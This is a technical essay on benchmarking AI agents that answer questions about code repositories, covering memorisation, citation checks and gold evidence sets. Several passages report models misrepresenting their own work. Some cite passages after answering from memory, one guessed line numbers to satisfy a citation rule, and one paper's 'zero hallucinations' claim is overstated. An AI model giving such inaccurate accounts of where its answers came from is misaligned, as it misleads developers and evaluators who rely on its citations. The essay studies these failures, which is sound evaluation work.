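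A third of the score is for specificity, which means naming files and functions. A model can do that from memory even when the rest of its answer is wrong, so a closed-book score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the answers were right. On the documentation questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 3.54 out of 5 for specificity without the repository, but only 2.43 for accuracy. Leaving specificity out lowers the average closed-book score on these questions from 0.63 to 0.57 and barely changes the gain from code. Depending on the model, only 3% to 13% of closed-book answers scored 0.70 or more.

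A single judge, GPT-5.4, gave all of these scores, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with human graders or a second judge. It may grade closed-book answers more harshly or more leniently than the others because they contain fewer file names. That would distort the differences between conditions, whereas equal harshness in every condition would not.

The gain from code also does not measure how well a model reads. DeepSeek gained 0.450 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.331, yet their code-only scores were almost identical. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek a strong code reader and a weak memoriser, but it gained more only because its closed-book score was lower. Claude also wrote the reference answers, which may have raised its own closed-book score. Memory can also help an agent that has the code, because one that already knows how Django is organised will find the right file sooner.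 Some of the gain from code may therefore depend on remembering the project.

The documentation was likely to help from the start, since the reference answers for those 100 questions came from it. The small size of the gain is more informative. Agents could apparently work out much of the documentation's content from the code, or remember it.

Developers rely on comments, especially to learn the reasons behind a design, so stripping them changes the task to reading undocumented code. It also leaves familiar cues in the names of functions, classes and files. The closed-book condition is more useful for measuring recall, and it leaves the repository unchanged.

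### Filtering out what models already know

SWE-QA-Pro used answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter out questions that are too easy without the repository. Lyu and colleagues converted each answer's score into standard deviations above or below that model's average, then averaged the three results for each question. They discarded the questions with high averages but don't report the cut-off or how many they discarded. The method ranks questions against each other, so some will always look easy, even if no model knows much about any of them.

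On the remaining 260 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.7 out of 50 when answering directly and 40.7 as an agent with tools. Its correctness score rose proportionally more than its total, from 3.3 to 7.3 out of 10, because relevance and clarity hardly changed.

But this 13-point gap is partly a product of the filter, since Lyu and colleagues removed questions that Claude could answer directly. The models they didn't use for filtering offer a fairer comparison:

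| Model | Used in the filter | Direct | With tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25.5 | 39.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 27.7 | 40.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 26.6 | 33.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 27.6 | 38.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.7 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 26.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when both answered from memory, and also had a higher correctness score (2.84 against 2.51). The filter probably removed many of the questions that Gemini could answer from memory, since Qwen3-8B is unlikely to know more about these projects than Gemini does. A gap of around 10 points, which is still large, is probably a better estimate for a strong model.

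The filter also goes out of date. It reflects what three models could answer when Lyu and colleagues built the benchmark, and later models may be able to answer more, particularly now that the questions are public. The filter also biases the sample against common questions about well-documented behaviour, which developers often ask and models tend to answer correctly without the repository.

Lyu and colleagues' other precaution was to choose 26 "long-tail" repositories. However, the list includes Sphinx, seaborn and xarray, which are also in Code-QA-Bench, where Zhang and colleagues class them as well-known projects. Pillow and yt-dlp, also on the list, are not obscure either.

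SWE-QA-Pro uses less popular projects than SWE-QA, the earlier version, but its questions cover a more representative range of topics. Lyu and colleagues sorted about 1.7 million GitHub issues into 48 topics and compared them with SWE-QA. SWE-QA had no questions on 14 of the topics, including installation problems, while 15% of its questions were on a web-routing topic that accounts for 1.4% of issues. SWE-QA-Pro has between four and nine questions on each topic. Its projects may still be unusual in other ways, such as how carefully their developers document them.

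### Answers that echo Stack Overflow

StackRepoQA takes its questions and accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a public website, so a model may recall an answer without reading the repository. Alebachew and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of the questions and concluded that high scores often result from reproducing Stack Overflow answers verbatim.

Their direct evidence is five examples of near-verbatim answers. They didn't measure the overlap across the whole sample, so the evidence doesn't establish "often". Some of the examples also have other explanations. In one, GPT-4o or Claude repeated the advice to replace Java's `int` with `Integer`. That is the usual remedy when a number may be missing, because an `int` can't be empty. Another answer shares the phrase "Stateful Behaviour" with the accepted answer about WireMock, a tool for simulating web services. WireMock's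 documentation uses that name for a feature, so the model may have recalled the project rather than the Stack Overflow page.

Comparing scores by question date gives better evidence of memorization. Without access to the code, Claude averaged 6.59 out of 10 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009 and p = 0.0024). Still, both models kept most of their score on questions they can't have seen, so remembering the accepted answer can't explain most of their performance.

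The drop may not be entirely due to memory. Newer questions may be harder, or may involve versions of the software that the models don't know. Access to the code raised Claude's score by 0.24 points on the newer questions and 0.41 on the older ones. If missing memories were the whole problem, it should have helped more on the newer questions.

Alebachew and colleagues also told Claude to ignore what it knew and rely only on code that its tools retrieved:

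| What Claude could use | Average score on project-related questions |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 6.54 |
| Retrieved code | 6.11 |
| Both | 6.95 |

The low score for retrieved code is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the answers were memorised, because two judges graded Claude's unaided answers but only one graded the run with retrieved code. Those two judges' average scores for the unaided answers were 5.88 and 7.21, so the choice of judge could easily produce a difference of 0.43. The instruction also asks a model to set aside its general knowledge of Java, which any developer would use, and nobody can check whether it complied.

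### Renaming the project

Another remedy is to keep the questions and disguise the repository. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a tool that does this each time an agent starts work. It rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders definitions within files, and rewrites some of the code without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The tool translates the agent's commands and its final patch back into the original names, so the usual tests still work.

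On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. The new names caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

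The tool also works for repository questions. On 144 questions from SWE-QA, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score hardly changed (73.0 to 72.4), but the model took 43% more actions. It could apparently make up for any familiarity it had lost by exploring more.

However, renaming removes useful information as well as cues to memorized code. A reader can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class involves database queries, but `LedgerSuite` is misleading, so even a developer who had never seen Django would work more slowly with the new names.

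To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues used 110 issues dated after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise does not add difficulty, but the sample is small. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only about five fewer issues.

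### When recall is a fair advantage

Developers don't care whether an assistant read the code or remembered it, as long as the answer is right. An experienced Django developer answers many questions from memory, and nobody calls that cheating. So it would be wrong to dismiss every score that benefits from recall. Its importance depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score:

| Claim | Does recall undermine it? |
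|---|---|
| The model can help people who use Django | Not much, if its answers fit the version they use |
| The model can answer questions about a company's private code | Yes, because it has no memories of that code |
| One model explores repositories better than another | Yes, because the other may simply remember less |
| A new search tool finds the right files | Yes, because the model may not need the files |
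| The answer describes the code as it is now | Yes, because the memory may come from an older version |

A closed-book run is the best routine check for the claims that recall from memory undermines. It takes little compute, since the agent uses no tools, and researchers can repeat it for every new model without discarding any questions. They can then compare two systems both on the full set and on the questions that neither could answer from memory. This subset has some of the bias of SWE-QA-Pro's filter, but the full results remain available.

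The last claim in the table needs a different test, because a closed-book run shows what a model remembers but not whether it relies on that memory when it can read the code. A researcher could change a fact in the repository and update the reference answer to match. In the timeout example, they could change HTTP_TIMEOUT in production.env from 10 to 15. An agent that reads the file will answer "15 seconds", while one that relies on its memory of the original project will answer "10 seconds". RepoReason's altered tests follow a similar principle. This method works well for values and behaviour, and it leaves useful names and comments in place. It doesn't work for questions about why developers made a choice, because nobody can change their reasons after the fact.

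## What a cited file or line proves

A citation such as `settings.py:6` can save a developer a long search, but how much it proves depends on what someone has checked about it. Naming the right line doesn't prove that the model read it, because the model may have recalled it from memory. A model can also cite a line that contradicts its claim, or add the citation after it has settled on an answer.

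### Five properties of a citation

In the timeout example, production.env sets HTTP_TIMEOUT to 10, which overrides the default of 30 in settings.py, and the outdated README says 60. Suppose a model claims "The production timeout is 10 seconds" and cites a source. Each citation below has the property in its row but lacks the next one (the line numbers are invented):

| Property | Meaning | A citation that has it but lacks the next |
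|---|---|---|
| Exists | The file and lines are there at the pinned commit | settings.py:40, which sets the format of log messages |
| Relevant | The lines concern the claim | README:12, which gives the timeout as 60 seconds |
| Supports | The lines are evidence that the claim is true | production.env:3 alone, which doesn't show that the client uses HTTP_TIMEOUT |
| Sufficient | The citations together establish the claim | client.py:14, settings.py:6 and production.env:3, added by a model that had already answered from memory |
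| Used | The model relied on the lines for its answer | |

A model can correctly cite the file it used and still give a wrong answer, because the file itself may be wrong. This happens when a model takes the incorrect value "60 seconds" from the README and cites the README for it.

The existence of a cited file or line is the easiest property to check, because a program can open the file at the stated commit and count its lines. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) did this in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* for an LLM-drafted catalogue of AI research software. Of the catalogue's 3,547 references to code, 3,306 (93%) led to an actual line. Another 102 gave a path that didn't resolve, sometimes because they pointed to a commit message or a notebook cell, which a file path and line number can't express.

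They then checked 538 of the catalogue's statements against the software and papers. They found no contradictions among the 44 statements about what kind of grader a system uses, but 10 of the 64 statements about design patterns were contradicted. Only 230 of the references appeared next to a particular claim. The rest were listed for the page as a whole, so a reader could open the right line and not know which claim it was meant to support.

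*MagTrace* (2026) tests models on questions about magnetic materials. When a model cited scientific papers without being able to search for them, 21 of the 122 citations with a readable abstract (17%) contradicted the claim. These papers were real, so a check that only confirms that cited papers exist would have accepted all 21.

Giving someone only the cited lines tests whether those lines are sufficient. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *VulContextBench* on 111 commits that had introduced security vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27% of attempts when it saw only the code change, and in 75% when it also saw the code annotators had selected as evidence. The test doesn't show whether the other 25% failed because the selected code was insufficient or because GPT-5.5 failed to use it.

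### Precision and recall for the timeout answer

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have enough support from their citations. Take an answer with three claims, all of them true:

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The client uses settings.timeout when the caller passes none | client.py:14 | Yes |
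| That setting comes from HTTP_TIMEOUT | settings.py:6 | Yes |
| | README:12 | No, it doesn't mention the variable |
| Requests time out after 10 seconds | README:12 | No, it says 60 |

Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Two of the three claims have enough support, so recall is 67%. If the model cites production.env:3 for the last claim instead, precision rises to 75% and recall to 100%.

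Now suppose the model keeps the README citation and changes the last claim to "Requests time out after 60 seconds". This matches the README, so a grader who only compares claims with cited text will again give 75% and 100%. Both scores have gone up even though the answer is now wrong. Citation metrics measure whether an answer matches its sources, so a benchmark needs a separate score for correctness and a rule about which sources count as evidence for which claims.

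Published formulas differ. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about images, gives half credit for partial support and calculates precision for each sentence before averaging. For the version that cites production.env, that gives (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 83%, instead of 75%. Precision alone is also easy to inflate. A model can reach 100% by citing a source for its safest claim and none for the others, which lowers only recall.

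### Line ranges that overlap

Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, built a question-answering system around an automatic citation check. He tested it with six small open models on 180 questions about 30 Python repositories. The system works like this:

1. It searches the project's functions, classes and methods by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.45 and 0.55.
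2. It takes the four highest-ranked files, follows their import statements to related files, and raises the scores of those files.
3. It gives the model up to about 12,000 characters of the best code, spread over several files. The model has to cite at least one location in the form [file:start-end].
4. It checks that each cited range overlaps a piece of code that the model received.
5. If the model supplied no valid citation, the system adds the location of the top-ranked piece.

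Lines a to b overlap lines c to d of the same file if a ≤ d and c ≤ b. For example, a citation of lines 498–512 passes if the model received lines 492–664.

This calculation doesn't use the claim itself. Suppose the model received lines 1–20 of settings.py and wrote "The production timeout is 30 seconds [settings.py:6-6]". The citation passes, and it would still pass if the answer said 500 seconds. A citation of the entire file would pass too. Overlap shows that the model received at least some of the cited code. The check is useful because it catches invented files and line numbers, but as Arafat acknowledges, it can't assess whether the model interpreted the code correctly.

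The check can also reject good evidence. The system indexes only Python files, and its setup leaves out tests and documentation. It would therefore flag a correct citation of production.env as a possible hallucination.

Arafat reports 92% "citation accuracy", compared with 78% for search by meaning alone and 74% for keyword search alone. This is the share of responses with at least one valid citation, not the share of citations that are accurate. In 32% of the responses with a valid citation, the citation came from the automatic fallback in step 5. A fallback citation can't fail the overlap check, because it points to code that the system has just retrieved. On these figures, the models themselves supplied a valid citation in about 63% of responses. (The paper's rates for the six models average 76%, which doesn't quite fit.)

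The abstract also claims "zero hallucinations", but the results show hallucination rates of 2% to 19%, depending on the model. The claim seems to mean that no invented location passed the check.

The more useful result is probably that, on questions that needed several files, following imports raised the share of answers citing all of them from 58% to 82%. A manual review of 30 answers about two web projects found every explanation accurate. This review is better evidence than overlap that the cited code supports the answers, although Arafat doesn't mention a second reviewer.

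*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a broader check. An answer passes only if every identifier, file path and number in it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. The paper applies this check to 160 questions about where a Python function or class is defined, and it suits them well because the answer is little more than a name and a path. It would work less well for the timeout question. "HTTP_TIMEOUT" and "30" both appear in settings.py, so the wrong answer would pass. A correct answer could fail because it contained a number the model had calculated, such as the 50 seconds that five failed attempts take.

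### Rewarding file names

Zhang and colleagues included specificity in Code-QA-Bench's score because they saw the names of files and functions as the main evidence that an agent had explored the code. On the 100 documentation questions, however, every model with access to the repository averaged at least 4.78 out of 5 for specificity, and models without access still averaged between 3.54 and 4.05. Naming files is very easy for an agent with a search tool, and the judge can't check what a named file contains because it doesn't receive the repository.

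When every agent gets nearly full marks for specificity, the overall score goes up and the gaps between agents shrink. Suppose one agent gets 8 of the 10 points for accuracy and completeness and another gets 6. They are 20 percentage points apart on those two criteria, but only about 13 percentage points apart once both get 5 out of 5 for specificity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specificity hardly helps to compare agents, and suggest replacing it with a measure of how many connections between files an answer traces.

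SWE-QA-Pro also calls for file names. Lyu and colleagues require answers to include file paths and line numbers, but none of their judge's five criteria specifically covers whether the cited lines support the claims, so a model could cite the wrong lines and lose little of its score.

A strict citation rule can cause false citations. nilenso's *Our approach to evals with megasthenes* describes developing a tool that answers questions about repositories. When the model had seen only a file's name, the pressure to cite a line led it to guess a line number. The developers changed the rule so that the model may give a line number only if a tool has displayed it, and otherwise links to the whole file. Every link also includes the commit.

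The LLM judge checks whether an answer's evidence supports it, but receives only the question and the answer. It can detect an unsupported leap in the reasoning or a quoted line of code that contradicts the conclusion, but it can't open the cited files, so it will miss a link to the wrong function.

Scoring only the file names also hides differences between models. On VulContextBench, agents list the code that shows why a change is dangerous. Li and colleagues score these lists by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost level when only the files are scored, at 0.69 and 0.68, but GPT-5.5 scores 0.37 and Gemini 0.20 on the code cited within those files.

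### When people and GPT-4o judge support

A person or a model has to judge whether a cited passage supports a claim. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on this task in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a long-running series of competitions for search systems, and RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search. The study concerns web text, not code, and one of its queries was about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships.

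The judges read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. For 22 topics they worked from scratch, and for another 14 they could see GPT-4o's label and change it:

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of sentence and passage | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Human and GPT-4o labels match | 56% | 72% |
| Human judges chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
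| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

The higher match in the second column doesn't show that the labels were more accurate. The human judges had seen GPT-4o's answer first, so anchoring could explain much of the difference. The topics also differed.

GPT-4o was better at comparing systems than at judging single citations. Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 competing systems by citation precision and recall, and the rankings from GPT-4o labels were very similar to those from human labels (a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 for the topics labelled from scratch, where 1 means the same order). But GPT-4o's labels for single citations matched a person's 56% of the time, so they are much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular link can be trusted.

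The human labels weren't a reliable standard either. Another person re-judged 537 of the disagreements. For those labelled from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases, with the original human judge in 31%, and with neither in the rest. If this person was always right, and the original judge and GPT-4o were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the human judges about 70%. This estimate is rough, and the new judge may have been lenient, having chosen "full support" in half of the cases. But the researchers found that the original judges had made mistakes, overlooking supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o's mistakes included giving partial support to passages that only shared a theme with the claim.

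These figures don't transfer directly to code. GPT-4o is an old model, and a line of code seldom states a claim in words, so a grader often has to trace what the code does before judging whether it supports the claim. The study also covered only one passage per sentence, although systems could cite up to 20, so it didn't test whether an answer's citations were sufficient when taken together. The main lesson for builders of repository benchmarks is to measure how well their own judges assess support before relying on them.

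### Citations added after the answer

A citation can be correct and still misrepresent where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this post-rationalisation, where the model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage that fits. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense.

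Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a better control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and recorded which passage it cited. Then they copied four words from its answer onto the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", even though the article about Ledger was still available.

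The control is a run without the added words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

This matters because the raw rate can be very misleading. In one variant, the researchers deliberately chose passages that the model already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the added words, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without that baseline.

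In the main variant, citations followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% on one based on other web pages. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 57%, because the original study used a much larger model and didn't subtract a control. Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model to give correct answers did no better. That makes sense, since their training rewarded the answer and not the choice of source.

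A model told to answer from the passages could also be following instructions when it cites the cartoon passage, because that passage contains the answer's words after the change. Khan and Bhuyan mention this possibility but didn't check cases by hand. The test can also miss post-rationalisation, because a citation that stays where it was may still have been added after the answer.

With code, the agent's record of tool calls provides some further evidence. If no tool displayed production.env, the agent can't have relied on its text during that run, but a tool displaying the file doesn't prove that the agent used it. Agents open far more code than they cite. On VulContextBench, Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86% of the code that annotators had marked as evidence but cited 13% of it, and GPT-5.5 viewed 73% and cited 36%. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that an agent didn't see the code.

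Changing a value in the repository can expose answers from memory, and it also tests more directly whether the agent used what it cited. If the agent still answers "10 seconds" and cites a line where the value is now 15, it didn't take the number from that line.

### What different parts of a project can show

Two citations in the same format can be very different kinds of evidence. One of the failures that nilenso found was that the model cited code comments as proof of what the code does. These are the main kinds of evidence a repository offers, applied to the timeout:

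| Evidence | Example | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment or documentation | The README says 60 seconds | What the writer intended or believed | The code may have changed since |
| Definition | settings.py has a default of 30 | What the code does as written, for given inputs | Another file may supply a different input |
| Test | A test expects 30 seconds when HTTP_TIMEOUT isn't set | The behaviour that developers expect in that situation | The test may fail, or nobody may run it |
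| Run | A production request gives up after 10 seconds | What happened on that occasion | Other settings may give another result |

Running a program usually gives the strongest evidence of what it does, but other sources are better for some claims. A comment may show why developers chose a design, which a run can't. A README that gives the timeout as 60 seconds is good evidence of the documented value, which may be what a technical writer wants to know.

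The test file shows what the developers expect the program to do, and a passing run shows that the program did it. An agent that cites the file without running the test has shown only what the developers expect.

A path and line number can't identify a run of the code. For readers to check a run, an agent would have to give the commit, the command, the relevant settings and the output. A benchmark that accepts only file citations would reject this record, even though it may be better evidence than any line in the project.

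### "Nothing calls this function"

Some correct answers have no line to cite. Suppose a developer asks whether she can delete a function called `legacy_timeout`, and an agent answers "Yes, nothing calls it". The agent can cite the function's definition, but that only shows the function exists. Under a rule that every claim needs a supporting line, this answer would have a citation recall of zero.

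Models already cite less for short answers of this kind. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), which tests models on text, found the lowest citation rates on yes/no questions. Models tended to begin with a bare "yes" or "no" and add sources only a sentence or two later, if at all. A strict rule could lead them to add an irrelevant citation or omit the claim, which is the most useful part of the answer for the developer.

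A better rule is to accept a search as evidence. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin did this for negative statements in their catalogue, such as that a system has no LLM judge. They required a record of the commit, the paths and patterns searched, and the empty result, and they counted any negative statement without that record as not demonstrated. For `legacy_timeout`, the agent could write "A search of all files at this commit for `legacy_timeout` finds only the definition". Anyone can repeat the search in a few seconds, which is often quicker than deciding whether a cited passage supports a claim.

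But the search can miss callers, so it doesn't prove that nothing calls the function. A program can build a function's name while it runs, such as by joining "legacy_" and "timeout", and a search for the full name won't find that call. If the project is a library, other people's software may also call the function. The agent should mention these possibilities if they are realistic for the project, since the developer is about to delete code.

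Agents may not gather this evidence unless someone asks for it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when agents used a tool that maps the connections in a codebase, only 0.6% to 6.3% of their queries were for a function's callers, while most were to read code. The coding tasks may not have required finding callers, and the agents could have found them with an ordinary text search, so the figures don't show that agents neglect to look for callers.

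Requiring citations is worthwhile for most technical claims, because a developer can check a good citation much faster than she could find the code herself. It makes less sense to hold every claim to the same standard. nilenso's developers require a link to source code for technical claims, accept a link to a folder for remarks about how the project is organised, and ask for no link for judgements that follow from evidence already given. A benchmark could add recorded searches as evidence for claims that something is absent from the repository.

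Such claims are also more common than they seem. "The production timeout is 10 seconds" is true only if nothing else sets HTTP_TIMEOUT after production.env does. The three cited lines show how the value gets from the file to the client, but a deployment script could still replace it with 20. To rule that out, the agent has to search for other places that set the variable and report that it found none.

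## When the truth is spread over many files and reached through tools

The timeout example is hard to label for two separate reasons. The truth is distributed across client.py, settings.py and production.env, so even someone with all three files side by side would have to combine them. It is also tool-mediated, because the annotator who writes the reference answer, the agent and the judge each see only what their own searches and runs return. If they all use a search tool that skips .env files, none of them will see the production value, and they may all agree on 30 seconds.

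When the evidence is spread over many files, scoring that accepts more than one route through them can solve much of the problem. It can't make up for a file that nobody opened, so evaluators also need to be able to check what each person or model saw.

### Two routes to the same answer

Benchmark builders who score an agent's evidence usually compare it with one gold context, the files or lines that annotators marked as needed. Suppose the timeout project also has a test that sets HTTP_TIMEOUT to 7 and checks that a request with no timeout of its own gives up after 7 seconds. An agent could run this test, see it pass, and read the value 10 in production.env. It would then have good evidence for "10 seconds" without opening client.py or settings.py. That makes two sufficient sets of evidence:

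- Set A: client.py:14, settings.py:6 and production.env:3.
- Set B: test_client.py:20, with a passing run, and production.env:3.

Let S₁ to Sₖ be the sufficient sets and C the locations that an agent cites. Best-match recall is the share of each set that the agent covered, taking the highest result:

best-match recall = max over i of |C ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

| The agent cites | Recall against A | Recall against B | Best match |
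|---|---|---|---|
| All of set A | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 100% |
| All of set B | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 100% |
| client.py:14 and test_client.py:20 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 50% |

If A is the only gold set, an agent that followed B gets 33% recall even though its argument is valid. Best-match recall corrects this and still gives a lower score to the last agent, which never found the production value. Merging the sets into one list of four locations would not work for recall, because the agent that followed B and the agent with incomplete evidence would both get 50%. A merged list does make sense for precision, since an agent that cites both routes shouldn't lose points for the second.

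Partial recall is still hard to interpret. An agent that cites client.py and settings.py but misses production.env gets 67% recall, yet would wrongly conclude that the timeout is 30 seconds. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) gives the example of a question about how long a delivery took. The answer requires two dates, but a measure that checks only whether a system found a gold record gives full marks for either date alone.

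Fact-checking researchers already store alternative sets of evidence for the same claim. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a collection in which claims from the FEVER dataset have 2.1 gold evidence sets on average, most of them only a sentence or two long. Listing every set is much harder for a repository, because tests, type hints, documentation and calling code can all repeat the same fact.

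If the list omits some sufficient sets, best-match recall can be too low but not too high, as long as every listed set is sufficient. How often this matters for code is unknown. For long documents, *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that in 28% of 196 questions, a passage outside the gold set supplied a required fact by itself.

Removing evidence to see whether it was needed doesn't solve the problem either, because when two files contain the same fact, a reader can answer from either one and the test makes both look unnecessary. *CoverSynth* (2026) notes this effect of redundant evidence. A more practical approach is to review any correct answer that cites a set of evidence not on the list. The reviewer gives a fresh grader only the cited lines, adds the set to the list if they are enough, and rescores every system. The list will then favour routes that the tested agents have taken, so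 a new agent that takes different routes may start with an unfairly low score.

### ContextBench: from the gold patch to the gold context

*ContextBench* (2026), released in February, adds gold contexts to 1,136 issues from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two similar benchmarks. They cover 66 repositories and eight programming languages, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult issues. Experienced developers produced the gold contexts as follows:

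1. An annotator starts from the gold patch and traces the functions, classes and data it depends on. This takes about 40 minutes per issue on average.
2. GPT-5 gets only the annotated code and makes five attempts at a patch. If at least one passes all the tests, the context counts as sufficient.
3. A second annotator removes redundant code from a context that passed, and the two agree on a final version.
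4. If all five attempts fail, two more annotators trace the code independently, each followed by the same check. The three annotators then settle on a joint version.

The resulting set of code averages four files, 20 functions or classes, and 460 lines per issue. The researchers call it compact rather than minimal because finding the smallest sufficient set in a large repository is generally infeasible. They therefore warn against using precision to strictly penalize a model for reading code outside the set.

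The check in step 2 protects well against a missing file. But these issues and their fixes are public, so GPT-5 may have passed some of the tests from memory even though the context was insufficient. Five attempts with the issue text alone would have shown how often this happens.

To test whether gold contexts depend on which patch is used, the researchers took 82 issues with more than one test-passing patch and traced a context from each patch. On average, contexts for the same issue shared 95% of their combined code. This suggests that small differences between patches have little effect on the gold context. It is weaker evidence about other ways of finding the necessary information, because the researchers chose semantically equivalent patches and traced them all by the same procedure. An agent might learn what it needs from a test or a caller that the procedure doesn't reach.

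ContextBench compares an agent's context with the gold context by file, by block (a whole definition, such as a function or class) and by line. These are the results for four models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, on a subset of 500 issues. Each cell gives recall, then precision:

| Model | Files | Blocks | Lines | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% / 67% | 63% / 45% | 59% / 37% | 53.0% |
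| GPT-5 | 68% / 71% | 65% / 37% | 61% / 30% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% / 69% | 48% / 58% | 40% / 49% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% / 75% | 39% / 63% | 31% / 53% | 36.4% |

The models look fairly similar at the file level, but at the line level GPT-5 covers almost twice as much of the gold context as Gemini. The models rank in the same order by file recall as by success rate. The researchers take this as evidence that finding the right code predicts solving the issue, but four models are too few to establish much of a correlation.

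The pattern is weaker when GPT-5 runs in five different harnesses. mini-SWE-agent has the highest line recall (61%) but resolves fewer issues than three of the others. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the code, resolves the most issues (51.2%), though its line recall is slightly lower.

The recall figures also mix finding code with reporting it. Before submitting a patch, the agent lists the code it used, and ContextBench scores that list. Gemini and Devstral left out about 43% of the gold code they had seen, compared with 18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude. The researchers interpret these omissions as a failure to use the code, but an agent could also use a function without listing it. The instructions exclude tests and documentation from the list, so the route through test_client.py could never get full credit.

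### Lines that successful agents consulted

The gold context can also come from agents' behaviour. In *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system receives an issue and a repository and must return a ranked list of code regions within a fixed number of lines. According to OpenTrain's copy of the abstract, the benchmark covers 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten languages. The ground truth consists of lines agents consulted in independent runs that solved the same issue.

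The line budget is sensible because without one a system could reach full recall by returning the whole repository. It also rewards systems that put the most useful code first. According to the abstract, these exploration scores correlate strongly with whether an agent then repairs the code.

Successful runs are better evidence of what an agent needs than a guess, but it matters how they are combined. SWE-Explore starts from the regions that the successful runs have in common. In the timeout example, one run might follow set A and another set B. Each would have sufficient evidence, but the only line they share is production.env:3, which isn't enough because it doesn't show that the client uses HTTP_TIMEOUT. Taking everything that either run read would include files that they opened but didn't need. Keeping each run's evidence as a separate set would preserve both routes.

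The evaluation may also favour systems that explore the way those agents did. An agent that searches by keyword finds code that matches its keywords, so a system that finds equally useful code by similarity of meaning could score lower.

### Useful files without a label, and questions without a file

Whatever the method, annotators will leave some useful files unmarked. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests how well systems find the files an agent should read next, such as the relevant tests for a code change or the source file behind a failing test. Its labels come from development records, and Qin and Xie state that they are not exhaustive. They report how much of the retrieved text lies outside the gold files, but only as a diagnostic, because some of that text may be useful.

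Their main measures are how many gold files a system finds, how high it ranks them, and how many fit into a fixed amount of text. A useful file that is unlabelled can still lower these scores somewhat. If a system ranks it first, no gold file can rank higher than second, and the unlabelled file uses up part of the text budget.

Finding the right file is also weak evidence that the system found the right code. The median gold file has 515 lines, while the median labelled evidence is 27 lines, or 4.7% of its file. The embedding model Qwen3-8B found the most gold files in its top 20 results but ranked fourth when Qin and Xie scored lines instead of files.

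The benchmark has 345 samples with gold files and 82 with none. In 50 of the 82, maintainers had traced an issue to a dependency, an outside service or a user's mistake. The other 32 are controls that pair an issue with the wrong repository. Recall is undefined when the gold set is empty, so Qin and Xie instead check whether the system abstains. It abstains if its best match scores below a threshold.

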